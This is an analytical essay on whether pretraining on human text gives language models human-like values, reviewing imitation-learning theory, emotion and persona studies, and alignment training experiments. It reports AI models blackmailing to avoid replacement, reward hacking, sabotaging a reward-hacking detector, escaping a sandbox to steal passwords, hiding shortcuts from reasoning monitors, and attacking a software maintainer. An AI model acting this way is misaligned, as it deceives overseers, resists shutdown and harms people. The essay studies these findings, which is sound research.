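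A change in values can take far fewer bits. Suppose a pretrained model continues a story about a lost wallet, and the finder returns the wallet in half of its continuations. If further training raises that to 99%, the gain is log₂(0.99 ÷ 0.5), or just under one bit. A model that is honest half the time and one that is honest nearly always could therefore differ by less than 1% of the bits in Byrnes's example. His calculation is a good argument that pretraining supplies most of a model's abilities, but it can't show that pretraining determines which behaviours the finished model will favour.

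### The actress and the drunks

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that imitation can make a model sound human, but deny that it makes the model human inside. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, they imagine an actress who learns to predict each drunk in a bar individually. If she got drunk, she might confuse one drunk with another, and her predictions would get worse. Adjusting her brain after each mistake would therefore steer her away from drunkenness. For the same reason, they say, a model that learns to predict people's accounts of taking drugs shouldn't end up thinking like someone on drugs.

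They extend the argument to anger. People can predict what an angry friend will do by letting part of themselves be angry, but a model can't do this because it has no brain like the friend's. They also imagine a model trained only on the kindest things people have ever said. They say it might move them to tears, but that its kindness "wouldn't be real".

*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* adds an argument based on the genomic bottleneck. The genome had no room for a complete guide to when lying is safe, so evolution made people look honest in a simpler way, by making them care about honesty. Gradient descent adjusts billions of parameters directly, so it can store a huge number of separate patterns for when people tell the truth and when they don't. It therefore has less need for evolution's simpler solution.

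This contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, the model Yudkowsky and Soares use as an example, on about 15 trillion tokens, or about 37 for each of its 405 billion parameters. The model therefore has to compress its training data too, although nowhere near as much as a genome does.

The actress argument works better for drunkenness than for kindness. A model that was permanently drunk or permanently kind would predict most people badly. But a model can predict Alice better if something like her kindness shapes its words while it writes as Alice and stops doing so when it writes as Carol. The argument therefore rules out permanent states but not temporary ones, which researchers can look for.

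The comparison also assumes that there is someone behind the role. A real actress has a life outside the theatre and wants to be paid, so we learn little about her from her lines. It is less clear what in a pretrained model would correspond to the actress. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a range of views. At one end, the model is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears a friendly character as a mask and has goals of its own. At the other, it is more like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals, so any goals belong to the character. The paper doesn't settle on either view. Yudkowsky and Soares give good reasons to think that the machinery behind the character is unlike a person, but it doesn't follow that the machinery has strange goals.

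### Whether a good imitator needs drives

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment online, defends almost the opposite view in *Motivating Alignment of LLM-Powered Agents* (2024). He argues that the characters a language model simulates behave the way evolution shaped people to behave, so human psychology applies to them. He cites as evidence the details of many jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions).

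Dearnaley finds this only partly reassuring. He sees pretraining as distilling many people into one model, which absorbs their competitiveness and ambition along with their consideration for others. If he is right, Heylighen is wrong to hope that language models escape the evolved appetite for dominance, because human text contains plenty of traces of it. The difficulty would then be making sure that a model's consideration for others outweighs its competitiveness and ambition.

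In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind make a narrower claim that doesn't depend on psychology. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had it, so an AI that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a person. They conclude that the better an AI imitates people, the less likely it is to cause human extinction, whatever goes on inside it.

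Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments for the opposite conclusion. One is that "achieve this goal in the best possible way" is a simpler rule than "achieve it as a human would", so a learner might adopt the simpler rule and take over the world to make certain of success. They reply that even very thorough human work looks nothing like taking over the world, and that a system clever enough to do so could surely tell the two apart. Another argument is that an imitator must contain a planner to predict people who plan, and that the planner might start pursuing its own ends. They reply that a planner only produces a plan. If the imitator uses it to predict how someone would order computer parts, nothing carries out some other plan in the real world.

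The hardest case is a model that has a hidden goal, imitates people so well during training that the goal isn't removed, and acts on it later. Such a model would need one component to predict what a person would do and another, the schemer, to approve the prediction every time. Cohen and Hutter argue that this constant approval adds nothing, so gradient descent should put the schemer's parameters to better use. They concede that this is "not a knockdown argument".

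Their case is fairly convincing for a system that only imitates, but it is about extinction, not good values: a perfect imitation of a swindler would still empty an elderly client's account. It also provides little evidence about a system with abilities or power that no person has had, since there is no human behaviour to compare it with. In a discussion of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, another essay by Byrnes, one reader expected optimists to reply that a system built on human imitation might keep human-like goals as it became more capable. That is possible, but it depends on how the system generalises, and accurate imitation in ordinary situations can't guarantee it.

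### How small errors grow

An imitator that is accurate at each step can still go badly wrong over a long task. For example, a driving system that learns from recordings of good drivers might drift slightly towards the verge. The good drivers never went there, so the system has no examples of how to get back. It then makes a larger mistake, which takes it even further from anything in the recordings.

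In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get. Suppose the imitator makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, as long as it is in the kind of situation that the expert would be in. Each mistake costs 1, and the task has *T* steps. If the imitator always recovers, the expected cost is about εT. If it never recovers, a slip at the first step spoils all *T* steps, a slip at the second spoils *T* − 1, and so on. The expected cost is then roughly

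ε × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) ≈ ε*T*² ÷ 2

Ross and Bagnell proved that the number of extra mistakes an imitator makes can grow in proportion to its error rate times the square of the task's length, but no faster. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000 and a task of 1,000 steps, an imitator that recovers from its mistakes makes 0.1 on average, while one that never recovers from its first makes nearly 50. A year later, with Geoffrey Gordon, they published a remedy called DAgger. The imitator acts, an expert marks what it should have done in the situations it reached, and the imitator trains on those corrections too.

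Language models can go off course in a similar way, because each new word depends on what they have already written. If a model writing as a patient teacher makes one sarcastic remark, the text now resembles that of a sarcastic teacher, which makes further sarcasm more likely.

Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that errors don't have to compound like this, even without an expert to correct them. They studied imitators that learn by giving a high probability to the expert's recorded actions, which is also how pretraining works. In the simplest case, where the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the extra cost is at most about

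*R* × log(*N*) ÷ *n*

Here *R* is the maximum total reward for the task, *N* is the number of rules the imitator might learn, and *n* is the number of complete demonstrations. The formula doesn't include the task's length, *T*. If every step has its own reward, *R* grows with *T*, so the imitator's shortfall in reward grows in proportion to *T* instead of *T*².

Every demonstration tests the imitator's rule at every step. Suppose a wrong rule departs from the expert's behavior somewhere in 1% of tasks. The chance that none of 1,000 demonstrations reveals the difference is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. A rule that matches every demonstration will therefore rarely depart from the expert at any point, so there are few errors to compound.

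Human text only partly meets the conditions for this result. The imitator must be able to learn the expert's actual rule. But someone writing a condolence letter may have seen the widow's face and felt something, and a model that sees only the letter can't learn a rule that depends on either. The guarantee also covers only tasks of the same kind as the demonstrations. Foster, Block and Misra therefore weaken the claim that imitation must fail over long tasks, but they don't show that a model will stay kind in a situation no one has written about.

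### Human-like emotions inside a model

Researchers can now look for human-like motives inside models. If a pattern of internal activity appears whenever a text involves guilt, the model represents guilt. If changing the pattern changes the model's behaviour, the pattern is also a cause of that behaviour. A stable motive would also have to keep guiding the model across different roles and situations, including when acting on it had drawbacks.

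*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study so far. The researchers work at Anthropic and studied one of the company's own models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions without naming the emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. The result was an "emotion vector", a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to an emotion such as fear or pride.

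The vectors respond to meaning and not just to emotional words. In one test, a user wrote that they felt great because Tylenol had taken away all their pain, and asked for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose in the message from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous amount, activity along the "terrified" vector rose, although the user still sounded happy.

The vectors also affect what the model chooses. Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, then converted its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, a lead of 212 points means winning about 77% of the time.

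In another test, the model played an email assistant that learns that a new system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him in 22% of trials. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72%, while adding the same amount of "calm" or reducing "desperate" lowered it to zero. The team also gave the model programming tasks that no honest solution could pass. As they raised "desperate" from its lowest setting to its highest, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. In one example, the model cheated without any sign of desperation in what it wrote.

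This is strong evidence that the model represents emotions and that these representations cause some of its behaviour. They also seem to come largely from pretraining, since their patterns of activity before and after further training correlated at 0.83 for neutral prompts and 0.67 for difficult ones. A model has no human brain to reuse, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, but it has built something from text that serves part of the same purpose. This also gives some support to Dearnaley's worry, since the model seems to have picked up people's tendency to do terrible things when desperate.

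There is much less evidence of a stable motive. The vectors mostly follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words, whereas a person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The model uses the same vectors for itself, the user and characters in stories. Sofroniew and colleagues also trained a detector to find a lasting emotional state in a speaker. It picked the correct emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded to passages with little emotional content, so they didn't trust it. A lasting state could still exist in a form that their methods miss.

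These temporary states are consistent with the actress argument, but they are not social drives as Byrnes describes them. The model represents the current speaker's feelings separately from the other speaker's, so it has the information in "this person feels bad". In a brain, that signal would act as a reward or penalty and change what the person learns to want, whereas in a finished model it can only change what the model writes next.

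### Characters and how firmly they hold

If emotions belong to whichever character is speaking, a model's behaviour depends on which character it plays and how reliably it stays in that role. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studied this in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers told each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and asked it the same 240 questions in every role, under five different instructions. They looked for the main ways the models' internal activity differed between roles.

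In all three models, the largest difference was between roles that resemble a helpful assistant, such as reviewer or consultant, and more theatrical ones, such as bard or ghost. When Lu and colleagues pushed a model's activity along this direction, away from the assistant's end, the model became more likely to say it was someone else. When they pushed harder, it often started to talk like a mystic. The direction therefore affects behaviour as well as representing something about character.

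It probably comes from pretraining too. The pretrained version of Gemma showed nearly the same main differences between roles as the finished model. Some of that similarity may come from shared texts, because the pretrained model was given answers that the finished model had written. But pushing pretrained models in the same direction also made them write more like coaches and consultants, and shared texts don't explain that as easily.

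The study counts against a stable motive. The models stayed in character when helping with programming and practical questions, but often drifted in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted so far that it encouraged suicidal thoughts. It stopped doing this when the researchers kept its activity within the normal range for an assistant. A caring person usually becomes more careful when someone is in distress, but the model became less careful. Lu and colleagues conclude that further training only "loosely tethers" models to the assistant's character.

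The characters a model imitates can also have motives that come from fiction. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about the need to hide a secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", the stock example of a dangerous AI's goal. Its training had very probably never rewarded it for making paperclips. The completion shows that the model had learned a well-known story, but it is little evidence that the model had the goal itself.

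A simpler experiment by Marks and colleagues tests whether a model's preferences affect what it writes when it isn't speaking as the assistant. A user writes that a coin will decide between two tasks, such as a probability problem with dice and a program for poisoning a city's water, and the text breaks off just before the result. The model then continues the user's message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the coin choose the harmless task 88% of the time and the poisoning 1% of the time. Over 50 versions of the test, it consistently favoured the task it preferred, while the pretrained model it came from split the results close to evenly.

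Sofroniew and colleagues found that when the same pretrained model answers as an assistant, it already prefers mostly the same activities as the finished model, though the finished model likes harmful tasks less. Together, these results suggest that pretraining gives preferences to the characters a model plays, not to the model as a whole. Preferences that extend beyond the character seem to need further training.

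### Tests of altruism, approval-seeking and guilt

Most behavioural tests use finished chatbots, so they can't easily separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. They can show whether a model acts as a person with a certain motive would, but not what happens inside it.

The dictator game is a common test of altruism. One player gets $10 and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. In a standard model from economics, a player who keeps *k* dollars values the result at

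*k* − β × (*k* − (10 − *k*))

as long as they keep at least half. Here β is how much they dislike having more than the other player. Each extra dollar they keep gains them 1 and costs them 2β, so they share equally if β is above 0.5 and keep everything if it is below. In 2025, Thomas Cook, Sophia Kazinnik and colleagues reported that most of the language models they tested favoured equal splits, and disliked inequality more than people did in similar experiments. When they disguised the social side of the game, the models kept more.

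The results show a consistent pattern of sharing in one setting, but not a motive that lasts when the setting changes. The models have also read a great deal about the dictator game, which may explain some of the sharing. *What Do LLMs Want?*, a newsletter essay with the same title as the paper, goes too far when it argues that models have no preferences to measure because changing one noun can change their "values". People have preferences, and their choices can also depend on a name. In a 2004 study, about two thirds of people cooperated in a game called the Community Game, and about one third did when the same game was called the Wall Street Game.

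Politeness allows a test closer to Approval Reward. If a friend asks what you think of a disappointing cake, you have to weigh honesty against their feelings. The Kempner Institute's *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models* uses a model of how people make this choice to estimate how much weight AI systems give to each side. Models trained to reason step by step gave more weight to information than to making people feel good. An instruction to make someone feel good reversed this. In models whose training the researchers could follow, the choice of pretrained model and pretraining data had a more lasting effect than the choice of feedback data or training method. This supports the idea that pretraining shapes such trade-offs, but a single instruction can change the balance, so the balance isn't a stable motive.

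A model that flatters people can seem to want their approval even if it doesn't. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found that their largest models agreed with the user's stated view more than 90% of the time on some questions about philosophy and AI research. The models did this even after pretraining alone, before anyone had rewarded them for pleasing people. They could have picked it up from written conversations, where people often talk to others who share their views. The blogger nostalgebraist later ran a similar test on OpenAI's pretrained models and didn't find the effect, which suggests that it depends on the training text or the format of the questions.

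Guilt is harder to test because it should lead someone to admit or repair harm even when nobody else knows about it. Sonnet 4.5 has a "guilty" vector, but this shows only that the model represents guilt. In the blackmail test, reducing the "nervous" vector made blackmail more common and the model's moral doubts rarer, so something like unease seems to restrain the model. That unease could be fear of getting caught rather than guilt, and only guilt would support an internalised norm.

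In a better test, researchers would let a model cause harm that seemed untraceable, see whether it made amends, and then check whether it stopped doing so when they suppressed the "guilty" vector. The model would have to believe that no one was watching. The final version of Sonnet 4.5 recognised the blackmail scenario as a test so often that it never blackmailed anyone, which is why Sofroniew and colleagues had to use an earlier version.

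## What further training does to human-like values

After pretraining, developers train a model further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning. Some rewards depend on human ratings, and others on whether the model completes a task that a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes its tests. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes predicted that rewards for pleasant answers would make a model's kindness more common but no more dependable, and that rewards for success would then erode it.

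### Byrnes's prediction

Byrnes divides a pretrained model's behaviour into three parts: niceness that lasts when circumstances change, niceness that lasts only while it is useful, and everything else, such as rambling or bad temper. He expects lasting niceness to be far more common than the conditional kind, as it is in human text.

Suppose the two kinds of niceness have shares of 45% and 5%, and bad temper and rambling make up the other 50%. Training on human ratings removes most of the bad temper and rambling, because raters can see them. But raters can't tell the two kinds of niceness apart, just as the young thief's parents couldn't tell by watching whether their child had learned "never steal" or "steal when unseen". Both kinds therefore grow, toward 90% and 10%, and their ratio stays at 9 to 1.

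Rewards for success can change that ratio. A model willing to tamper with a test can do everything an honest model can, and more. Suppose this makes conditional niceness 10% more successful, and each round of training multiplies its odds by 1.1. After 50 rounds, its odds have grown by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, from 1:9 to about 13:1. The numbers are invented, and gradient descent adjusts a single network instead of choosing among separate rules. But the example shows how much the prediction depends on whether dishonesty is rewarded. If graders catch most of the cheating, the factor falls below 1 and the same training favours honesty.

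Byrnes accepts that developers can improve on their early training, when many tasks had bugs that let models succeed by cheating. He compares the trade-off to an exchange rate, in which developers gain competence but worsen the ratio of lasting to conditional niceness. He doesn't know whether they can avoid worsening it at all. Even a bug-free measure of success might favour a model that is willing to secretly copy itself and gather resources, because doing so would help an AI pursue almost any aim more effectively.

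Byrnes agreed with most alignment researchers that the chatbots of the time were probably not plotting against anyone. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), went further in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He thought that choosing between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what an average person would want would be a close call, and that he would probably pick Claude, but he was still very worried about later models. Good behaviour in current chatbots therefore doesn't refute Byrnes. Experiments that change a model's training and measure what happens to its values are a better test.

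### Advice, documents and stories

In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to train its models not to do this. The researchers measured how often models misbehaved in three fictional situations, where a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials on average.

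Training the model on about 10,000 similar situations in which an AI resisted temptation helped surprisingly little. Training worked much better when the AI's answers also included reasoning about its ethical obligations. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the user had the dilemma and the model only gave advice, produced equally good results.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour in the three situations |
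|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar situations, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In a typical advice conversation, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The model's reply followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's explanation of how Claude should act and why. These conversations are quite unlike the tests, where the model controls an email account or other tools and has something to lose.

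The gains also differed in how well they carried over to other situations. Anthropic runs automated audits that look for many kinds of misbehaviour in many settings. Training on situations like the tests did not reduce misalignment in these audits, while the model trained on advice showed the least misaligned behaviour overall. The same pattern appeared in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like situations, almost never committed blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. Training directly on a test is therefore risky, because the model can stop failing the test while much of its misbehaviour remains.

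Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model should learn why an action is right as well as what to do. Their best evidence is the drop from 15% to 3%, because every example in both sets showed good behaviour. But they produced the better set by instructing a model to be transparent and leave final decisions to people, so the answers may have differed in more than their reasoning. The quality of the advice also mattered. When the team skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution more closely, misbehaviour was 19% instead of 1%.

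Documents worked as well as conversations. Kutasov and colleagues trained a pretrained model on texts about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs, and the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail. Many described an AI getting through an ordinary difficult conversation, with a narrator explaining how it dealt with criticism or kept calm. The researchers don't know whether this psychological detail mattered, or whether any stories about kind AIs would have had the same effect.

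They also explain why the models misbehaved. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, and they think that a model in a dramatic situation with tools fell back on what AIs do in science fiction. Sonnet 4's behaviour supports this, because it sabotaged cancer research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. A person who couldn't bear to sabotage cancer research wouldn't do it under a different name. The training seems to have attached good behaviour to a character, and the attachment was still incomplete in Opus 4.5, which gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?"

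The gains lasted through later reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. Byrnes's prediction is about rewards for success, so this result doesn't directly test it. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

A related experiment bears more directly on the young thief. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had models read documents about how they were meant to behave before the usual training on examples. Two models given identical training on examples could then end up with different values, depending on what they had read. Alexander had suggested that evolution gives children a bias that determines which lesson they take from a punishment, and here text supplied a bias of that kind. This doesn't show that text can supply the particular bias people have, or one as durable.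 But premise 4, that training doesn't recreate what the drives do, is harder to defend if reading can change what a learner concludes from the same lessons.

### Texts about AI in pretraining

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such texts work from the beginning of training. They suspected that models behave badly partly because the internet contains many stories and warnings about AIs behaving badly, a possibility known as self-fulfilling misalignment. They trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, they added invented documents, about 1% of the total, to the ordinary text. These showed AIs in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

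The team then gave each model thousands of scenarios and asked it to choose between two actions in each, acting as an AI assistant. In one scenario, the assistant is designing its successor and can either follow its developers' specification or secretly make the successor loyal to itself. The invented documents covered situations like those in only some of the scenarios.

| Pretraining text | Bad choices, questions the documents covered | Bad choices, other questions |
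|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing bad ones, and the effect carried over to questions that the documents didn't cover. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of this training gave most of the benefit. The average score on seven tests of general ability fell slightly, by at most 4 percentage points.

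The model plays an AI assistant by predicting what one would do, so it is less of a concern here that kind sentences only teach a model to predict kind sentences. However, Tice and colleagues measured only choices between two written options, and picking the honest option in a quiz is much easier than staying honest through a long task that is going badly.

Tice and colleagues also gave all four models the same further training on conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. When then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about good AIs made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model that had read ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model that had read about bad AIs also did better than the ordinary one. They suggest that later training may more easily remove bad behaviour that a model has learned to represent clearly. If so, the effect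 of a text depends on the training that follows, and developers can't predict it only from whether the text sets a good example. None of the further training rewarded success at difficult tasks, so this study doesn't test Byrnes's prediction about erosion either.

### Training that rewards cheating

A model is *reward hacking* when it earns a reward without doing what the reward was for. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, which tested what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat at programming, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's reinforcement learning, choosing tasks on which the tricks worked. In one trick, a program ends early and reports success, so the computer records a pass for tests that never ran.

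The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in other ways that the training had not rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about how to hide harmful goals. When they asked it to help with a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

Training on human preferences then made the model behave well in ordinary chats, but it remained misaligned when it used tools. This fits Byrnes's prediction quite well. Rewards for success made the model less trustworthy, and rewards for pleasant answers improved its behaviour only in situations like those the rewards covered.

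Another result fits his account less well. The researchers added one line to the instructions during training, telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. Cheating was rewarded just as much as before, so the reward alone can't have caused the wider misbehaviour.

A likely explanation is that the model had learned from human text what sort of character cheats. Suppose a decent programmer would cheat without permission 5% of the time and a ruthless one 90% of the time. As with the young thief, each rewarded cheat multiplies the odds of "ruthless" to "decent" by 18. If the instructions permit cheating, both characters might do it 90% of the time, so rewarding it doesn't change the odds. On this account, the model became malicious because it had absorbed human ideas about dishonesty.

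*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, without first reading documents about how to do it. The model sometimes found new tricks in unfamiliar tasks but didn't become more malicious in general. Reading such documents may therefore have contributed to the damage in MacDiarmid's experiment, though the two studies also used different models and tasks.

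Anthropic researchers have since trained one of the company's larger models on 80 real training environments with known loopholes. In simulated security tests, the model then broke out of its restricted environment, stole passwords and attacked other organisations' computers to get an answer key. It had never attacked anything without permission before this training. Yet it behaved well in tests with no obvious grader, and the researchers did not find it trying to preserve itself or gain rewards beyond the task.

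This is close to niceness that lasts only while it is advantageous. The model was harmless where harm brought no reward, so ordinary tests of its behaviour would have missed the problem. But Byrnes predicts a system that behaves well now to get a better opportunity later, and this model didn't seem to plan beyond its current task.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Most recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for signs of cheating. In one Google training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning as well. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise the content of a model's reasoning.

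The figures come from a small training run described in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which wasn't part of any released model. During training, words related to cheating became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while features typical of cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning cheating about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

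Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that the 26% rise means it took 126 at the end. Silent shortcuts then rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. The 61% fall in suspicious words therefore greatly exaggerates any improvement, and someone who relied on it would have thought the penalty was working while the model cheated more.

The penalty applied to incriminating text that the grader could read, and the model stopped writing that text. This resembles a child learning "don't get caught" instead of "don't steal", but a child who steals in secret knows that its parents could find out and tries to prevent it. The Google figures don't show that the model had any idea of a grader. Gradient descent can make incriminating words less likely directly, without the model forming a plan to hide anything.

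The shortcuts themselves were still visible in the model's solutions. If a child takes biscuits in plain view and writes about it in a diary, and the parents punish only the diary entries, the child will probably stop writing them and keep taking biscuits, even if the child has every normal social drive. The Google case is therefore good evidence that the penalty was badly aimed, but almost no evidence about whether the model lacks social drives.

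Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has published a closer parallel to "steal when unseen". One model was told not to use code for its intermediate calculations. Its written reasoning went from whether anyone would know if it did, to the possibility that someone could inspect what it ran, to the conclusion that it had better obey. Such reasoning isn't always a faithful account of why a model acts, but the stated reason for obeying here was the risk of inspection.

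Reading a model's reasoning may also become less useful as models improve. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has unusually strong control over what its reasoning shows, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test for it didn't exist yet.

### Recent models

In December, seven months after Kutasov and colleagues reported their results, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier successes, because Kutasov and colleagues had also found that the most obvious kind of training generalized badly. But it suggests that Anthropic hasn't been able to turn their better methods into a general solution.

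In September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, for safety reasons (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was supposed to carry out more complex tasks with less human help (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*). According to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, it did worse than its predecessor at staying within what users had authorised and at reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*). Byrnes would expect this result, a more capable model that is less honest about its actions. However, a single model is weak evidence for a trend, and OpenAI caught the problem in testing before release.

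Some newer models, however, cheat far less. The security company Gray Swan measured how often 20 models cheated on everyday tasks. The French article *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes* reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of trials and OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) also reports that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. So developers can, at least for now, raise competence and reduce measured cheating at the same time. Byrnes could reply that the tests count only cheating that testers can detect, and that training against it might leave undetectable cheating in place.

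Failures outside the laboratory show why that reply matters. Anthropic (2026) describes a case in which a volunteer who helps run matplotlib, a popular programming library, rejected code from an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. Few developers would have thought to test for that situation.

### Missing drives, flawed rewards or narrow data

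These experiments show that training data can give a model values that guide it in new situations. Training on advice to users made a model less likely to blackmail anyone, and training on invented stories changed its choices on subjects the stories never mentioned. The experiments also show that a model may keep its values in a chat but lose them when it has tools, or keep them under one name but not another.

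Flawed rewards and narrow data explain these failures better than missing social drives do. None of the models has social drives, so their absence can't explain why one model cheats nearly 80 times as often as another, or why one extra line of instructions removes most of the damage from reward hacking. Narrow data fit the blackmail results, since broader training fixed much of the problem, while flawed rewards fit the cheating at programming and the Google accident.

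People with ordinary drives also cheat when the incentives are bad enough. In 2011, state investigators named 178 teachers and principals in Atlanta who had taken part in cheating on pupils' tests, often by correcting the answers, after years of pressure to raise scores. But many colleagues under the same pressure did not cheat, and some reported those who did. Social drives may be part of the reason, along with fear of the consequences.

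The absence of drives could still matter indirectly. A person in an unfamiliar situation still has innate reactions to other people's pain and anger, whereas a model has only what it can extrapolate from training. That would make every gap in the data and every loophole in the rewards more dangerous. Without drives, values would also be less stable in a system that keeps learning. Byrnes argued that a person's learned desire fades unless the reward function keeps supporting it. If a model's rewards don't support its kindness, long training on other things should gradually weaken it, even when those rewards have no loopholes.

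An experiment could separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time. Researchers would start with copies of one pretrained model. Some copies would get narrow training in values, such as examples of refusing blackmail, and others would get broad training with reasons, as in the work of Li and Kutasov. All would then learn the same difficult tasks through reinforcement learning, with loopholes left open for some copies and closed for others. Another group would also get a stand-in for a social drive, such as a reward that rises and falls with the welfare of simulated people affected by the model's actions. Finally, the researchers would test every copy in unfamiliar situations where cheating would give an advantage, continue the task training for a long time, and test again.

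| Change to the training | If flawed rewards are the main cause | If narrow data are the main cause | If missing drives are the main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the loopholes | Most failures stop | Little changes | Some failures stop, perhaps only for a time |
| Broaden the training in values | Little changes while loopholes remain | Most failures stop | Some failures stop, perhaps only for a time |
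| Add the stand-in for a drive | Little changes while loopholes remain | Little changes | Most failures stop |
| Continue training on tasks without loopholes | Values last | Values last if the training in them was broad | Values fade, except in copies with the stand-in |

The last two rows matter most because the prediction from missing drives differs most clearly from the other two there. The studies by Kutasov, Tice and their colleagues don't test either row, since they didn't give any model a stand-in for a drive, or train a model in values and then train it for a long time on task success alone.

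Any additional reward might change a model's behaviour, so the comparison should include another group that gets a reward of the same size for something irrelevant, such as using short sentences. Researchers also can't be sure they have found every loophole, and an undiscovered one could make values fade for reasons unrelated to drives. A model that recognises a test may behave well only because of that, so researchers would have to look for signs of recognition in its internal activity as well as in what it writes.

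## Evolving social drives in simulation

Researchers could try to make up for the missing record of selection by evolving simulated creatures, in the hope that social drives would emerge again. Yudkowsky told Alexander that to get humans again, you would have to rerun "something a lot like Earth".

Game theorists often study cooperation with the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. In any single round, each player gains by defecting (refusing to cooperate), but both are better off if they keep cooperating. Yudkowsky said that our ancestors played a messier version, with unreliable reputations and a contest between liars and lie-catchers that neither side quite won.

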